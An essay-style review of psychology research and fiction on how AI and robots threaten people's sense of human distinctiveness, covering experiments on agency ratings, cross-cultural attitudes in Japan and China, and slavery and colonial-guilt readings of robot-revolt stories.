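Most people now encounter AI as text on a screen, without a humanlike face. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 920 Chinese participants on how such systems affect people's idea of humanity. The experiments focused on agency, the capacity to think and act.

In the first experiment, some of the 240 participants read that robots such as ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot had reached a remarkable level of agency. Others read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a third group read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, such as planning and communication, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 5.20 after the text about Roomba, 5.01 after no text, and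 4.65 after the text about ChatGPT. The difference between the two texts was about 0.6 standard deviations.

The second experiment, with 350 people, gave a similar result. The text about ChatGPT also strengthened people's feeling that the line between humans and machines was blurred (5.10 against 4.09), but this feeling accounted for only about a fifth of the drop in the importance of agency. In the third experiment, 330 people read either that robots' agency was similar to humans' or that it was fundamentally different. Those who read that it was similar rated agency as slightly less essential to humans (4.63 against 4.84). In both experiments, ratings for the capacity to feel stayed above 6 whichever text people read.

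Xu and colleagues conclude that people protect their sense of being special by playing down the importance of whatever machines do well. But the question they asked participants allows a simpler explanation. Someone who has just read that ChatGPT plans well may decide that planning is essential to robots too, without valuing it any less in people. The average ratings also stayed on the human side of the scale, so participants still associated thinking more with humans than with robots.

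The psychologists Santoro and Monin avoided this problem by asking how essential each trait is to being human. According to Stanford University's business school, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees. Those who read about AI rated personality, morality and relationships as more essential to being human. Xu and colleagues found no such rise for feelings, possibly because their comparison group had also just read about robots. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will eventually get used to AI's advances or keep finding new ways to tell humans from machines.

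People may not be able to keep relying on feelings to set humans apart from machines. *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, by pilyoung, describes a study in which people who had encountered ChatGPT began to question whether even the capacity to feel is unique to human minds. This conflicts with the steady ratings in China, so it is too early to say how people will react to machines that talk convincingly about emotions.

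Blurring the boundary between humans and machines may also harm people. According to *AI-induced dehumanization*, people credit AI systems that have social and emotional skills with something like a human mind. They then see other people, such as human employees, as less human and treat them worse. The effect is weaker when the AI also has abilities that no human could have, which remind people of the difference. If this is right, Italians who agreed that androids could damage relations between people had grounds for concern beyond their pride.

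People who feel threatened by a machine do not always avoid it. In a doctoral dissertation, Grundke had 104 people work with a NAO robot and 589 with a simulated AI that could do parts of a job better than humans. The participants felt their status was threatened, but contrary to Grundke's expectations, those who felt this more strongly were also more willing to interact with the machine.

### Feeling less special is not the same as fearing extinction

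The fear of losing human distinctiveness is separate from the fear of extinction, and somebody could feel one and not the other. When the AIs in *Her* outgrow people, they hurt only human pride, so the threat is almost entirely to identity. In the paperclip thought experiment, the machine kills everyone, but it doesn't resemble a person or compete with people at anything they take pride in.

Identity threat is closer to the fear of replacement, since people who pride themselves on belonging to the cleverest species could lose that status. But none of the experiments measured that fear by itself either. The closest item was the Italian statement that the robot "will soon control humans". Ferrari and colleagues averaged it with the other three, though they acknowledge that the four cover different fears. They also found a similar pattern for each, so people who saw an android's face were apparently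 readier to expect robots to take control. That suggests a link, but people who dislike how something looks may readily believe other bad things about it.

Identity threat would not by itself produce a fear of extinction. People might also infer from a machine's human appearance that it has human motives, including a desire for power. Or they might believe that humanity's existence is worthwhile only while humans are exceptional, so losing that status would feel like losing the reason to survive. Researchers could test the first idea by giving the same AI system a human face for half the participants and a plain box for the others, then asking how likely such systems are to end humanity. If the estimates differ, the face has affected the fear. If participants find the version with a face more insulting but no more dangerous, feeling insulted and fearing extinction are separate reactions.

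Identity threat is also a problem for people who would welcome successors to humanity. The artificial heirs that Lavazza and Vilaça describe would closely resemble particular people, but in the experiments closer resemblance made people more uneasy. A robot that reproduced a dead woman's voice and habits might preserve more of what mattered about her, and for that reason disturb her neighbours more.

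### Slavery, empire and guilt

One common explanation for why so many stories about robots end in revolt is that they are really about slavery. Bailey (2014), in *Rude mechanicals*, an essay for the Australian magazine *Overland*, reads *R.U.R.* as the revolt of a slave class. He thinks Americans took to the story so eagerly because of their country's history of slavery and colonialism. In his view, robots are one of the last groups people can still openly treat as "Them". Complaints that robots take jobs, or will turn on their masters if given too much freedom, repeat what people have said about human minorities.

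Fiction gives this reading some support, though Bailey offers no measurements. In *Frankenstein*, the creature weeps when he hears about the fate of America's original inhabitants. He later calls Victor "Slave" and tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master". Mary Shelley wrote the novel while Britain still allowed slavery in its colonies.

Some evidence also suggests that people think about robots and human outsiders in similar ways. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes research by the psychologist Adam Waytz and colleagues, in which people who feared automation were more likely to support punitive immigration policies. In one study, people who imagined losing their job to a robot were more likely to say that immigrant workers should be the first to lose theirs. The researchers attribute this to a belief that any gain for outsiders must be a loss for locals. The research supports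 Bailey's comparison between robots and minorities, but it does not connect the fear with a memory of slavery.

Ancient Greece is a problem for the slavery reading. Greeks owned slaves, and Aristotle connected slaves with automatic tools when he wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Yet Hephaestus's golden maidens never rebel, so slaveholding alone is evidently not enough to produce stories of robot revolt. A defender could say that the stories also need the modern belief that slavery is wrong, which would make masters feel guilty. This version is easier to test because it implies, for example, that white Americans whose ancestors owned slaves should fear a robot revolt more than Black Americans whose ancestors were enslaved.

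Guilt over colonialism is a slightly different explanation. Colonisers arrive from elsewhere and take over a country, whereas slaves rise up from within, so colonial guilt suits stories in which a more capable kind displaces humanity. Samuel Butler published his letter about machines in colonial New Zealand in June 1863, a month before British troops invaded the Māori lands of the Waikato. The timing suggests a link, but the letter never mentions Māori and compares future humans only to animals. If colonial guilt explained the fear, the fear should be weaker in countries that never had overseas colonies, yet *R.U.R.* comes from such a country, which had itself only just left the Austrian empire.

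A broader explanation is that people fear being treated as they have treated others, including animals. This fits the sources best, from the human farms of *The Matrix* to Vinge's comparison with animals and Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with Indigenous peoples. But it is so broad that almost any story would fit it, because people have done nearly everything to one another at some time. To test it, researchers could remind some participants of factory farming before asking them about superintelligence. If the reminder made no difference, or if people who see nothing wrong with factory farming were just as afraid, that would count against the explanation.

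### Does Japan really not fear robots?

Japan could help test the colonial explanation, because it ruled Korea and Taiwan until 1945. If guilt about an empire makes people fear robots, many Japanese people should fear them, but a popular claim is that they don't. Bailey quotes a master of *karakuri*, Japan's tradition of wooden automata, who told him that Japanese workers replaced by robots move elsewhere in the company. Western workers lose their jobs, he said, so Westerners imagine the robot as a devil. Other writers have suggested that East Asian cultures are more tolerant of things that cross boundaries between categories.

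A Japanese team led by Hiroko Kamide showed Japanese people videos of humanoids and androids in everyday situations and analysed comments from 900 of them. Many feared that someone would use the robots for evil, or that robots would threaten human relationships, human identity and humanity in general. Kamide's team developed a questionnaire from such comments, and Ferrari and colleagues took their four statements about damage from that questionnaire. The Italians who rated whether a robot lessened the value of human existence were therefore responding to a worry that Japanese people had already expressed.

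Direct comparisons also give little reason to think that Japanese people are unusually relaxed about robots. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite studies in which Japanese participants disliked androids more than Americans or Australians did, and one in which Chinese participants viewed robots more negatively than Americans did. Another study found few differences between Japanese and American attitudes. Ferrari and colleagues cite surveys in which Japanese and European respondents differed little.

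The claim may be truer of stories. Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, made a heroic robot child one of Japan's best-loved characters, but Tezuka had already drawn a robot rebellion in his comic *Metropolis* (1949). One of the oldest stories of a lifelike automaton comes from the *Liezi*, a Chinese Daoist classic. An inventor named Yan Shi presents King Mu with an artificial man who sings and dances. When the figure winks at the king's concubines, the king wants to execute the inventor, who hurriedly takes it apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. The king is then delighted. As in the oldest Greek tales, the trouble involves a few people at one court, and nobody fears for humanity as a whole.

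A country's stories may therefore be a poor guide to what its people feel. Japanese participants disliked real androids despite their country's friendly fictional robots. Their dislike is consistent with the colonial reading, since Japan once had an empire, but Chinese attitudes are harder to explain that way, because European powers and Japan seized Chinese territory in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

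The cross-national studies are seriously limited because they date from 2014 or earlier and mostly concern attitudes to robots and androids, not expectations about AI's effect on humanity. Xu and colleagues' Chinese participants felt that ChatGPT blurred the line between humans and machines, and the *Qiushi* essay of 2026 warned of a threat to human survival, so neither worry is confined to the West. To find out whether either is more common there, pollsters would have to ask people in several countries the same questions about replacement and extinction.

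### Explaining a fear does not refute it

Bailey declares that an android uprising is as likely as a chimpanzee revolution, and his account of slavery and prejudice explains why people worry about it anyway. But like Kulveit's explanation of successionism, this account does not establish whether the belief is true. Planters in the French colony of Saint-Domingue who feared a slave revolt may well have had guilty consciences, and guilt might explain their fear. But the people they had enslaved did revolt in 1791, and went on to found Haiti. Likewise, proof that Americans imagine robot revolts only because of slavery would not show whether developers can control a superintelligence.

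The cause of a fear can still affect how much the fear is worth as evidence. If harmless things often set it off, it is weak evidence of danger, and people have to check for danger in other ways. The android experiments suggest that part of the public's unease is of this kind. Viewers thought the android Geminoid and the robot NAO were about equally capable, but in the main experiment they found the same claims of superiority more threatening with the android. Skin and hair have little to do with how dangerous a robot is, so this part of the reaction is poor evidence of danger.

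Other parts of the fear are more sensible. People felt more threatened by robots that could ignore commands, and whether a machine obeys is relevant to whether it is safe. Carlsmith's estimate, whatever its faults, rests on claims about incentives and alignment, and studying the psychology of people who believe those claims can't refute them.

If people judge danger partly by how human a machine looks, they may also worry too little about machines that don't look human. Ferrari's participants were least concerned about the robots that looked least like people, and a data centre looks even less like a person than those robots did.
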